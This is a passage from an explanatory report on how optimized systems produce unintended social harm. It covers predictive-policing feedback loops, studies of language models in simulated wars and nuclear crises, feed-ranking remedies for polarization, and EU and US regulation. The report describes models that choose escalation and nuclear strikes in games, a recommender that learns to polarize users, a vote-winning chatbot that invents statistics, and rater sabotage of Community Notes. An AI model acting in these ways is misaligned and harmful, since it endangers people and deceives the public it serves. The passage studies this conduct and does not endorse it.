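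Suppose the two districts have the same amount of crime, but past patrols have left 60 records in district A and 40 in district B. The officer finds a crime on one visit in ten. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer visits A about 600 times and B about 400 times, which adds about 60 records in A and 40 in B and brings the totals to about 120 and 80. The forecast will look accurate when checked against the new records, even though the two districts have equal crime.

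Small differences in crime can also lead to large differences in patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that if the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to one district and 11% of visits to the other, the system will eventually send every patrol to the second district, though its fair share is 52%. But this shift can be very slow. If each district starts with 50 records, the model's equations imply that the second district's share of patrols will reach 60% only after about 7,200 recorded crimes.

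The process speeds up if the system discards old records, as the commercial program PredPol did by training on recent data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with estimated rates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day, and discarded 1% of the records each day. Over 1,000 simulated days, the system moved towards sending every patrol to the first district, although that district had 56.7% of the crime.

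Reports from residents weaken the loop because they don't depend on where the police are. If reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight, the same model gives the first Oakland district about 60% of patrols, only three percentage points too many. This assumes that people in both districts report crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues doubt. Where residents distrust the police and report less, their reports will do less to weaken the loop.

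The proposed repair filters the forecasting program's data without changing the program. The police force keeps the record of each crime discovered on patrol with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols. In the first example, it would keep 40% of the 60 new records from A and 60% of the 40 from B, which is 24 from each. In simulations, forecasts then settled around the true crime rates.

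All of this evidence comes from models, and some field evidence goes against the worst fears. PredPol's makers said that their program used crimes that victims usually report, such as burglary and car theft, and left out drug offences. In 2018 Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues, two of whom had helped found PredPol, published a randomized trial in Los Angeles that compared patrols directed by an algorithm with patrols directed by human analysts. The proportions of people arrested from each racial and ethnic group did not differ significantly. This is evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more unequal in that city than ordinary police practice did. But ordinary practice may have had the same bias, and the trial does not show whether patrols under either method reflected the true pattern of crime.

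A program that predicts crime perfectly could still affect how residents feel about the police. More patrols might reassure people in a district or make them feel like suspects, and a burglary forecast doesn't account for either effect.

### Language models in simulated wars

In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US Department of Defense was testing five language models for military planning in a simulated conflict. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested how such models would behave if they made the decisions themselves. Eight fictional nations, all run by the same model, interacted for 14 simulated days. Each nation had a history and goals, and some wanted to overturn the existing order. Every day each nation could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, which ranged from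 trade deals to nuclear strikes.

The researchers scored each action by severity: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for keeping things as they are, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear strike. A nation's daily escalation score is the sum of its points. They ran ten simulations for each model in each of three scenarios. The table shows the averages for the neutral scenario, which began with no prior attack.

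| Model | Daily score per nation | Violent non-nuclear actions per simulation | Nuclear strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.78 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.87 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.79 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.44 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.10 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the training that makes models follow instructions and avoid harm, so its behavior is weak evidence about products that people use. Among the other models, GPT-3.5 escalated most. Its average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02 over the two weeks, an increase of 156% (the paper reports 256%). Average scores ended higher than they started for every model and scenario, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. All the models built up their militaries.

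The score can be misleading because it adds up actions, so a nation that takes many nonviolent actions can score higher than one that takes fewer but violent actions. Llama-2-Chat had the lowest score in the table even though it used violence and occasionally nuclear weapons, while GPT-4 scored twice as high without attacking anyone. Judging by the paper's counts, GPT-4 took about three times as many actions per simulation. For a government, the number of attacks would matter more than the average score.

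Rivera and colleagues suggest that the models may have picked up the tendency to escalate from writing on international relations, which deals more with how conflicts grow than with how they end. They have not tested this explanation. They describe the study as a proof of concept because the results may depend on the wording of the prompts.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

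At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a model threatened or began a strategic nuclear attack on its opponent's homeland. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when a rule that simulates accidents escalated an already extreme choice. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

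The game's rules help explain the high rate of nuclear use. After each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side wins outright once it is far enough ahead. Both sides lose forces in the fighting, but a player who makes concessions while the other attacks loses territory. Escalation was therefore a way to win, and earlier turns gave the models evidence that it worked. Real leaders who use nuclear weapons can expect consequences that the territorial score leaves out, such as civilian deaths, the loss of allies and their own removal from power.

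GPT-5.2's behavior also varied with the scenario. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Payne suggests that training on human feedback made the model restrained but that the prospect of certain defeat overcame this restraint. He can't confirm this without details of the training, and the games with deadlines also differed in other ways.

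Differences between models were just as large. When Claude played against itself, the game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. Two copies of GPT-5.2, in a scenario without a deadline, played 40 turns without either going beyond nuclear threats. These are single games in different scenarios, but they suggest that "AI escalates" is too broad a conclusion.

### From simulated leaders to real advisers

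In both studies, researchers gave existing models a nation's goals and a list of options and recorded their choices. They did not train the models on the outcome of a war, so the escalation came from some mix of the models' earlier training, the goals in the prompts and the rules of the game. Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender, by contrast, learned to polarize users because doing so increased its reward. A model trained to win Payne's game would probably escalate more, because the rules reward whichever side escalates further.

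A model that advises a leader also has less power than one that plays the leader. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. An official would almost certainly reject advice to launch an unprovoked nuclear strike, but might accept advice to move a fleet or issue an ultimatum. Rivera and colleagues warn that people who come to rely on a model may follow its suggestions with little thought.

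Even a careful official may not catch every mistake. Suppose a model makes three recommendations a day during a two-week crisis, 2% of them are dangerously aggressive, and the official rejects nine out of ten of those. The official still has about an 8% chance of accepting at least one dangerous recommendation.

Whether this makes war more likely depends on what the leader would have done without the model. Payne describes a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues that compared language models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive and more sensitive to how the scenario was described, although the researchers also reported broad agreement between the two groups. In that study, too, the models made decisions in place of people rather than advising them.

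A closer test would put teams of experts in the same crisis and give only some of them a model's advice. Half of the teams in each group could face a deadline, since GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most under one. The comparison should also cover moves short of violence, because a human adviser or leader is least likely to question those recommendations.

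## Can the objective be changed so that conflict does not rise?

Changing the objective can reduce hostility, sometimes with little downside. When Facebook stopped counting predicted comments and shares on political posts, angry reactions to those posts fell by more than half. Effects on how people feel about their political opponents have been much smaller. Most remedies also depend on a new measure that people may learn to game.

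### What a small weight can buy

Let v be engagement and t social trust, and suppose a feed can reach any combination on the curve

v² + t² = 1

A system that maximizes engagement (v) alone ends at v = 1, with trust (t) at 0. If its designers give trust a weight of 0.2, the system maximizes v + 0.2t and ends at v = 0.98 and t = 0.20. Engagement falls by 2%, and trust rises from zero to a fifth of its maximum.

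Engagement falls only slightly because the curve is almost flat near t = 0. A small gain of t in trust lowers engagement by about t²/2, so a weight of 0.1 still gives half as much trust and lowers engagement by only 0.5%. Something similar may be true of a ranker that has never taken trust into account. Among thousands of candidate posts, some will probably score almost as high as the top post and do much less damage.

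Real trade-offs may be steeper. If quarrels produce the engagement, each gain in trust might reduce it by a fixed amount, for example v = 1 − 0.5t, where v is engagement and t is trust, from 0 to 1. A weight of 0.2 on trust changes nothing, because a unit of trust adds 0.2 to the score and the lost engagement subtracts 0.5. Once the weight passes 0.5, the system switches from t = 0 to t = 1 and loses half its engagement. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a penalty for departing from "safe shifts" in users' preferences reduced engagement by 30%. A company would have to run experiments to learn the shape of its own curve, and it would also need a way to measure trust.

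### Removing signals that reward quarrels

A platform can change its objective without adding a new measure by deleting a term from the formula. People often comment on posts they hate and share posts to mock them, so a predicted comment or share doesn't reliably show that they value the post. Journalists reported in 2023 that when Facebook removed both predictions from its formula for political posts, visits fell by 0.18% and anger reactions to those posts fell by more than 50%. Bullying, inaccurate information and graphic content also declined. An earlier move away from engagement ranking for health posts had reduced misinformation by 12% and negative interactions by 7%.

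At that rate, a site with a billion visits a day would lose 1.8 million of them, which a company might notice but could easily survive. The benefit is harder to judge, because anger reactions would also fall if people saw fewer political posts, and a drop in reactions doesn't show that anyone came to dislike their opponents less.

X announced a narrower change in July 2026. Nikita Bier, then its head of product, said that posts would become more visible to "mutuals", people who follow each other. According to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026), he said that without this change the reply section felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". In his August statement about ragebait, he said that the reply predictor's boost for friends' posts was 15-fold and that ragebait had fallen by an order of magnitude.

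The evidence for that fall is Bier's statement. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reported no such improvement in its writer's own feed, though one feed proves little. Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social networks once understood* noted in July that X had not disclosed how strong the boost was or how it would measure success.

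The published weights suggest that such a boost would have mixed effects. In the later release of the code that Mick describes, a reply between mutuals earns 20 points, worth about 28 likes, while an ordinary reply is probably worth about seven likes. In the earlier example of the two library posts, the calm post has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.5% chance of a reply, while the provocative one has a 4% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply.

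| Author | Calm post | Provocative post |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger | 0.135 | 0.18 |
| Friend | 0.24 | 0.60 |

With the boost, a friend's calm post ranks above a stranger's provocative one. But among friends' posts, being provocative now raises a post's ranking more than it did before, because a reply still counts for more than a like.

X has also given more weight to signs that users don't want a post. By Mick's reading, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" rose from 43.2 points in August to 55.72 in the later release, equal to about 79 likes. The code also includes a 70% cut, which was switched off, for strangers' posts that draw unusually many reposts or link clicks relative to their likes, which X labels "negativity".

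### Rewarding approval across a divide

Bridging-based ranking favours content that people approve of even though they usually disagree with one another. Its best-documented use is Community Notes, in which X users write notes that add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the model that the algorithm fits to these ratings:

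predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and iᵤ is how lenient rater u is. The terms fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a single scale of viewpoint, which the algorithm works out from who tends to agree with whom. If the rater and the note are on the same side, the product of fᵤ and fₙ is positive and explains part of a good rating. The note's helpfulness, iₙ, is what remains after accounting for the other terms. The basic rule is to show a note if iₙ is at least 0.4 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

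Suppose 90 raters have fᵤ = 1 and ten have fᵤ = −1, and that μ + iᵤ is 0.2 for all of them. Everyone in the larger camp rates one note helpful, and everyone in the smaller camp rejects it. The equations 1 = 0.2 + iₙ + fₙ and 0 = 0.2 + iₙ − fₙ give iₙ = 0.3, so the note stays hidden. A second note is rated helpful by 70% of each camp and gets iₙ = 0.5, so it appears. Until February 2022, the platform used a majority rule that required 84% of raters to find a note helpful. Under that rule, the first note would have passed with 90% and the second would have failed with 70%.

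Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared contributors' behaviour in the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. Contributors split less neatly into two opposing camps after the switch, with the score for this falling from 0.74 to 0.65. But the share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%.

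The contributors therefore rated one another's notes more harshly but were less loyal to a side. This pattern also held among people who contributed in both periods, although other changes on the platform could explain it. Bertani and colleagues suggest that the rise in negative ratings may come from another incentive. New contributors must show that their ratings match the eventual consensus before they can write notes, and finding a flaw in a note takes less work than checking its sources. Ten independent evaluators scored a sample of notes from after the switch higher on average than notes from before it, but the difference was not statistically significant.

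Requiring agreement across camps also leaves many posts without a note. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that X published 8.3% of the notes people submitted between January 2021 and January 2025, after an average delay of 26 hours. Bertani and colleagues cite research showing that half of a post's reposts occur within about six hours. If the number of reposts still to come keeps halving every six hours, about 95% of reposts occur before the average note appears.

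The system may also be easy to sabotage. Truong and colleagues ran the algorithm on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters. In realistic conditions, it withheld over 40% of helpful notes even when every rater was honest. When about 12% of raters consistently marked down notes they thought were helpful, it published no helpful notes at all. The algorithm normally removes raters who often disagree with the consensus, but by that point the saboteurs had shifted it. X has further defences, such as detecting groups of raters who act together, according to *Gaming Consensus* (2026), so the live system may be harder to attack than its core algorithm.

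### Ranking by what users say they value

Another approach lets each user set the objective. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with the Schwartz values that Epstein and colleagues used in their audit of X. A language model again labels the posts, the user decides how strongly to promote or demote each value, and the system combines the labels and weights into a score. Someone who promotes caring and demotes dominance would see a post about volunteering at a food bank above one that boasts of humiliating a rival.

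Two experiments tested this on people's own X feeds. In the first, the weights came from a questionnaire about the user's values. In the second, users moved the controls themselves and watched the feed change. Participants then saw the new ranking and X's ranking without labels and had to say which was which. They could tell the two apart, though less well when they had adjusted several values at once.

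The rankings differed greatly. Across 188 feeds, the average Kendall correlation between them was 0.06, so they put a pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for two unrelated rankings.

These experiments show that people can shape a feed in ways they recognize, but not that the new feeds reduce hostility. A user can ask for more posts that express dominance, and a post about tradition can praise a local custom or attack the people who ignore it. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see, hostility fell mainly because posts from the other side disappeared. Controls that let people choose values but not political sides might avoid some of this filtering, but nobody has tested how they affect users' feelings about opponents.

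### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge did measure those feelings. Its organizers chose two rankers themselves and took three from a competition judged by outside experts. The table shows how each ranker changed people's feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X, and how much it affected an index of affective polarization, in standard deviations.

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Effect on polarization |
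|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, moral outrage and attacks on identity | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes, such as liberals taking conservative positions | Not significant |
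| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 |

The differences between rankers could be due to chance, so the table doesn't show which kind works best. Diverse Approval, the closest of the five to the bridging principle in Community Notes, has no clear result of its own. Add News didn't improve users' knowledge of the news, so it probably reduced polarization in some other way.

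The rankers had mixed effects on the platforms' business. People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranker may not offer the best combination of business and social results. On X, at least, a different ranker could reduce polarization and increase time spent. Time spent may have had room to rise because X's formula rewards reactions such as replies.

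Users also reported slightly worse experiences, by 0.038 standard deviations overall. Two rankers, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, caused most of this decline. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the organizers of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge suggest that news can be depressing and that having one's assumptions contradicted can be unpleasant. They also say they hadn't tested the rankers with users first.

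The study has some statistical weaknesses. Only 3,739 of the 9,386 people in the sample answered the final survey, though dropout rates did not differ between rankers. The researchers planned ten main outcomes and found significant changes in three. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance of at least one significant result and about a 1% chance of three or more, so it is unlikely that all three are flukes. The fall in polarization only just passed the usual threshold for significance, though the Piccardi experiment found an effect in the same direction.

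The rankers narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by 1.5 degrees, a small effect compared with other remedies. Stray and colleagues cite a review in which interventions such as a single conversation or video narrowed it by an average of 5.4 degrees. But the effects of those interventions tend to fade, and a platform can run a ranker for every user indefinitely. Several members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source project that will offer such feeds to users of Bluesky, a social network that lets people choose their own ranking algorithms.

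### Measuring conflict and feeding it back

Peacebuilders, who work to reconcile hostile groups without force, have long had to decide which conflicts to calm and which to let continue. *Orienting AI Toward Peace* (Stray, 2023), a presentation from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, applies their experience to recommenders, search engines and chatbots. The plan is to define what kind of conflict is acceptable, find ways to measure it, and build those measurements into the systems.

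Defining acceptable conflict is difficult because the usual criteria can give different answers. Stray lists several, including whether a conflict is violent, whether it keeps escalating and whether it comes from a misperception. A peaceful boycott that started with a false rumour would be acceptable by the first criterion but not by the last. To see how widely people share such distinctions, Stray planned to review writing about good and bad conflict in six languages.

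Surveys can ask people how they feel about opponents, but they are too slow to score every post. A classifier can score posts instantly. One example is a model trained on the Dignity Index, which rates how politicians speak on a scale of 1 to 8. The best classifier in Stray's comparison was off by an average of 0.64 points. Human raters were off by an average of 0.52, ranging from 0.28 for the most accurate rater to 0.84 for the least accurate.

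A ranker can then multiply the classifier's hostility estimate by a penalty weight and subtract the result from a post's score. Suppose the classifier rates the provocative library post at 0.6 and the calm one at 0.1. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the strangers' posts in the earlier table would score 0.12 and 0.125, so the calm one would rank first. Surveys could then show whether feelings improve along with the scores. They would need to continue for months, because Stray notes that users take three to six months to adjust to a new recommender.

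### The measure can fail too

A conflict score is another proxy, and proxies can measure the wrong thing. Stray and colleagues planned to reward "nuance" in posts and comments, but dropped the classifier after finding that it mostly detected length. If a platform had used it for everyone, users could have gained reach by padding their comments. The team also dropped classifiers for profanity and some other traits because they flagged too many constructive posts.

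People can also change the wording of a post but keep the hostility. A false rumour that a minority is kidnapping children needs no insults and may do more harm than a post full of them. A classifier trained on insults would miss the rumour, and a penalty on insults would give people who want to spread hatred a reason to write this way instead.

Human ratings have a similar problem. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that when Community Notes classifies a note as unhelpful, people who rated it helpful may receive negative feedback. This discourages careless ratings, but it also gives raters a reason to guess how others will rate. If enough of them do, agreement across camps is no longer evidence that raters judged the note independently.

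A platform can reduce these risks by keeping the penalty small and checking the results with a measure that isn't in the objective. Surveys work well for this because authors can't see whom the platform asks and gain no reach from the answers. If the hostility score falls for a year while people's dislike of their opponents keeps rising, the score is no longer measuring what it should.

### Calm can protect those in power

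People with a grievance often have to cause conflict before anyone listens. In a passage Stray quotes, the peacebuilder John Paul Lederach describes people who suspected that "conflict resolution" was a way to cover up the need for change. In their experience, quick solutions to deep problems brought good words but little change.

Some of the remedies carry this risk. The ranker that combined bridging with a penalty for toxicity demoted posts that expressed moral outrage. Such posts can come from a partisan who enjoys being angry or from a witness to police violence. In the Community Notes example, a note that only the smaller camp finds helpful gets the same score of 0.3 as one that only the larger camp finds helpful. The formula treats the two camps equally, even though one may have more power. If a majority refuses to accept evidence that it mistreats a minority, a true note about that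 treatment will stay hidden.

Designers can limit the damage by scoring how a post treats opponents instead of how much disagreement it causes. A post that accuses a minister of corruption and gives evidence would then keep its rank, while one that calls the minister's voters vermin would drop. This distinction is hard to apply because some accurate accusations are also insulting. A platform could test its classifier on posts from past protest movements before using it, and publish how many it would have demoted.

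### When a weak effort backfires

A small weight on trust helps in the circle example, but it can make conflict worse if people respond to the change. *Perverse Ethical Concerns* (Chang and Vong, 2021) models citizens who use a platform to learn about a fact, such as how well a vaccine works. The platform filters out misinformation and slants the news towards what each person wants to be true. In the model, conflict is the squared distance between people's estimates of the fact.

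Rational citizens begin with a shared belief of precision p, where precision is one divided by the variance. They correct for the slant they expect, and give the platform's news more weight the more precise they think it is. If its precision is x, the model implies that the average squared gap between two such people is

2x / (p + x)²

With p = 1 and x = 0.5, the gap is 0.44. If better filtering doubles x to 1, the gap grows to 0.50, because people rely more on news that still contains errors that differ from person to person. At x = 2 the gap is back to 0.44, and at x = 4 it is 0.32. The platform therefore has to make its news more than four times as precise before these citizens disagree less than at the start.

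A platform that gives conflict only a little weight may filter more and stop too early. Chang and Vong prove that the platform worsens conflict among rational citizens whenever this weight is below a certain threshold, which is zero if people's shared belief is weak to begin with. Conflict involving credulous citizens, who take the news at face value, always falls. The problem also disappears if people can see the algorithms, because the platform then accounts for how its choices affect their confidence.

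Chang and Vong did not test the model on data, and it does not cover hostility. People who have learned more about a vaccine and disagree slightly more about it may be better off than before. The result is still a reason to measure conflict after any change to a feed, because even a well-intended change that improves the filter is not guaranteed to reduce it.

### Who sets the weights

Each of these remedies requires someone to decide how much a calmer feed is worth. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge reduced polarization slightly but also made people's experience slightly worse, and no formula can determine whether that trade was worthwhile. The researchers chose the rankers, and participants didn't know which one they had. This arrangement is normal in an experiment but would be harder to defend on a platform with a billion users.

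Companies have the data and control the ranking, but they lose visits when they rank to reduce conflict. Governments wouldn't lose visits, but they are often the target of that conflict. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognize that a platform or a government could use value-based ranking to force its values on a population.

Leaving the choice to users avoids this, but the people who start the most fights may be the least likely to choose a calmer feed. Their posts would still reach others, and politicians would still have a reason to write for them. Users could instead vote on a default for everyone, much as players in Koster and colleagues' study voted on how to share money. A majority might then vote to hear less from a minority whose complaints it finds tiresome, so the voters would need to agree beforehand which kinds of speech the ranker must not demote.

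## How do law and oversight deal with these side effects?

The European Union requires the largest online platforms to assess their effects on public debate and elections, intended or not, but its fines so far have been for other violations. In the United States, courts have usually protected platforms from lawsuits over what they recommend. AI developers' own safety policies deal mainly with deliberate manipulation and contain little about unintended effects.

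### Why ordinary rules miss these effects

Many laws depend on what someone knew or meant to do. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that platforms had aided the group by recommending its posts. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, partly because the recommendation algorithms matched any material with any user likely to view it. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that they appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content".

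Rules about single items also fail, because each post in a hostile feed may be lawful and its effect on any one reader may be tiny. *Automatic Authorities* (Lazar, 2024) points out that a tiny influence on each voter in an evenly divided electorate can add up to a large one. Suppose a system raises the chance that each of 10 million voters picks party A from 50% to 50.1%. Party A can then expect to win by 20,000 votes, although 999 voters in 1,000 would have voted the same way without the system.

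Victims who sue also have trouble proving causation. Suppose ranking raises the number of political assaults in a country from 100 to 110. If nothing distinguishes the extra ten, each victim can show only a 9% chance that ranking caused the attack. Civil courts usually require more than 50%, so all 110 could sue and lose, including the ten who were attacked because of ranking.

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) compares two kinds of liability for learning systems. Under negligence, a claimant must show that designers acted irresponsibly in light of harm they could have foreseen and prevented. Under strict liability, the producer pays for the harm even if nobody intended it. Even then, the 110 victims would still have to prove that the system caused their harm. A regulator can look at the whole population instead, if it can get the data, most of which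 only the platform holds.

### The EU's duty to look for systemic risks

The Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its strictest duties on platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU. Under Article 34, they must assess risks at least once a year and before launching features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks listed in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes", as well as public security. Platforms must also consider how the design of their recommender systems influences these risks. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce these risks, which can include changing how content is ranked. Outside auditors check compliance every year, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

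These duties suit agnostic side effects because they cover foreseeable effects regardless of motive, but they are vague. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* describes the list of risks as broad and ambiguous, and the Act sets no measure of harm to civic discourse and no baseline for comparison. A company could compare this year's feed with last year's and find no change in hostility, without ever comparing either to a chronological feed.

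Platforms published their first assessments in November 2024, and Reich and Calabrese (2025) reviewed what Meta, Google, TikTok and X wrote about civic discourse and elections. A coalition of civil society groups reviewing the same round complained that companies wrote mostly about harmful content from users and too little about how their own ranking contributed. A company that describes the problem this way will tend to respond with more moderation and leave its ranking objective unchanged.

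The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) give more specific advice for elections. But DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* calls the DSA's record sobering after votes in Romania, Germany and Poland. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after reports of a coordinated TikTok campaign for one candidate, and the Commission opened an investigation into TikTok's handling of election risks. That case concerns people who may have exploited a ranker. It would be harder to bring a case over a ranker that had raised hostility without anyone exploiting it.

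The Commission has moved slowly. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* counts 20 preliminary findings and three fines: €550 million for AliExpress and €200 million for Temu, both online retailers, and €120 million for X. X's fine, from December 2025, concerned its paid blue checkmarks, its advertising archive and researchers' access to public data. The Commission tells critics that its decisions have to survive in court and that it wants better services more than penalties. It closed one case against Meta after the company promised changes, including easier reporting of illegal content.

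### Access for researchers

Most of the audits and experiments on X's feed relied on browser extensions, because the researchers had no access to the company's records. Since October 2025, when detailed rules came into force, researchers have been able to apply for platform data under Article 40 of the DSA. They apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data safe and need it to study systemic risks in the EU. If the regulator approves, it requires the platform to provide the data. A separate provision covers data that is already public, such as posts and view counts.

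A researcher with ranking logs could compare what millions of people saw with what a chronological feed would have shown them. Researchers could also use logs from several years to check whether political parties wrote more attacks after the ranking formula changed. But the platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets or weaken security. Article 40 also covers only data, so researchers can't use it to make a platform run a new experiment.

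### The case against TikTok's feed

The Commission has come closest to challenging an objective in a case about mental health. In November 2026 it announced preliminary findings that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the DSA. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, and this can do harm when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

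*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials called the accusation the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, and argued that these did harm through repetition. They analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and obtained internal documents. One official said they had not needed the exact algorithm. The Commission also found that TikTok had identified some of the risks in its own assessments but had not properly analysed them.

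TikTok can still contest the findings. A TikTok spokesperson calls the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate" and says the company gives users direct control over what they see (Cybernews, *EU finds TikTok's recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*).

A case about political hostility could use the same reasoning, since it would also involve lawful posts whose effect builds up, but the evidence would be weaker. When a journalist asked how such feeds might contribute to radicalization, an official said investigators had focused on mental health because the evidence there was strongest, according to Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), which relays a Politico report. Experiments on political attitudes have found average effects of a few degrees at most, and TikTok's lawyers would cite those results in its defense.

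The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users say they want and less to how long they watch. This would probably help someone stuck watching videos about dieting, but in politics it might mainly hide the other side's posts, as it did in Milli and colleagues' audit.

### The AI Act and political advertising

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique has the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

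Because the rule includes the words "or the effect", a provider can break it without intending the result. The other conditions are hard to meet. A feed that shows people more angry posts written by others doesn't deceive anyone, and few readers could point to a decision it changed. A chatbot that has learned to invent statistics because they win votes comes closer to meeting them, but a regulator would still have to prove that the false statistics caused significant harm.

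The Act also has a high-risk category for systems intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Providers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, and make human oversight possible. The category depends on intended purpose, so a feed built to raise engagement falls outside it even if it changes how people vote. It also excludes tools whose output voters don't encounter directly, such as software for organizing campaign logistics.

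That exemption clearly covers a program that plans a volunteer's route. It less clearly covers a model that writes 1,000 drafts and passes the highest-scoring one to a staff member, who posts it under the candidate's name. Voters read the model's words, so the exemption probably shouldn't apply, but a campaign could describe the model as an internal drafting aid.

These high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*The National Law Review*, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new date falls after France's next presidential election.

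A separate EU regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. Advertisers must label political ads and disclose who paid, how much, and whether they targeted particular groups. They need people's explicit consent to use their personal data for targeting, and they may not use profiles based on sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. Parties there now depend more on unpaid posts, whose reach depends on the platforms' ranking systems, so the regulation may have given them another reason to write posts that engagement ranking favours. Researchers could test this by comparing parties' posts before and after the change.

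The table shows how these rules would probably apply to two systems.

| Rule | What brings a system under it | Feed that raises hostility by accident | Chatbot trained to win votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSA, Articles 34 and 35 | Over 45 million EU users | Covered | Covered only through large platforms that carry its messages |
| AI Act, manipulation ban | Manipulative technique and likely significant harm | Probably not covered | Possibly covered if it deceives |
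| AI Act, high-risk duties | Intended to influence votes | Not covered | Covered from December 2027 |
| Political advertising regulation | Political advertising | Covers only the ads it carries | Covered if its messages count as ads |

These rules mostly don't cover optimizers used by governments. The AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that decide whether a person may receive public benefits, but not systems that set tax rates for a whole country. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes. Gilbert and colleagues look to administrative law, which requires officials to give reasons for serious decisions. They cite Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz's proposal that courts hold private AI systems to constitutional limits when those systems perform state functions.

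### The United States

American law makes it hard to sue platforms over how they rank posts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them from most liability for what their users post. In 2025, a federal appeals court applied it to a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped radicalize the gunman who murdered nine people at a Charleston church in 2015. The court treated ranking posts as part of publishing them and dismissed the case. Another appeals court had ruled the other way in 2024, in a case about a child who died after TikTok recommended a dangerous challenge. It held that TikTok's recommendations were the company's own speech, which Section 230 doesn't protect.

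The First Amendment separately protects a platform's own speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Florida and Texas laws that restricted how platforms moderate content. It sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts by its own standards. The majority expressly left open whether this applies to a feed whose algorithm responds only to how users behave.

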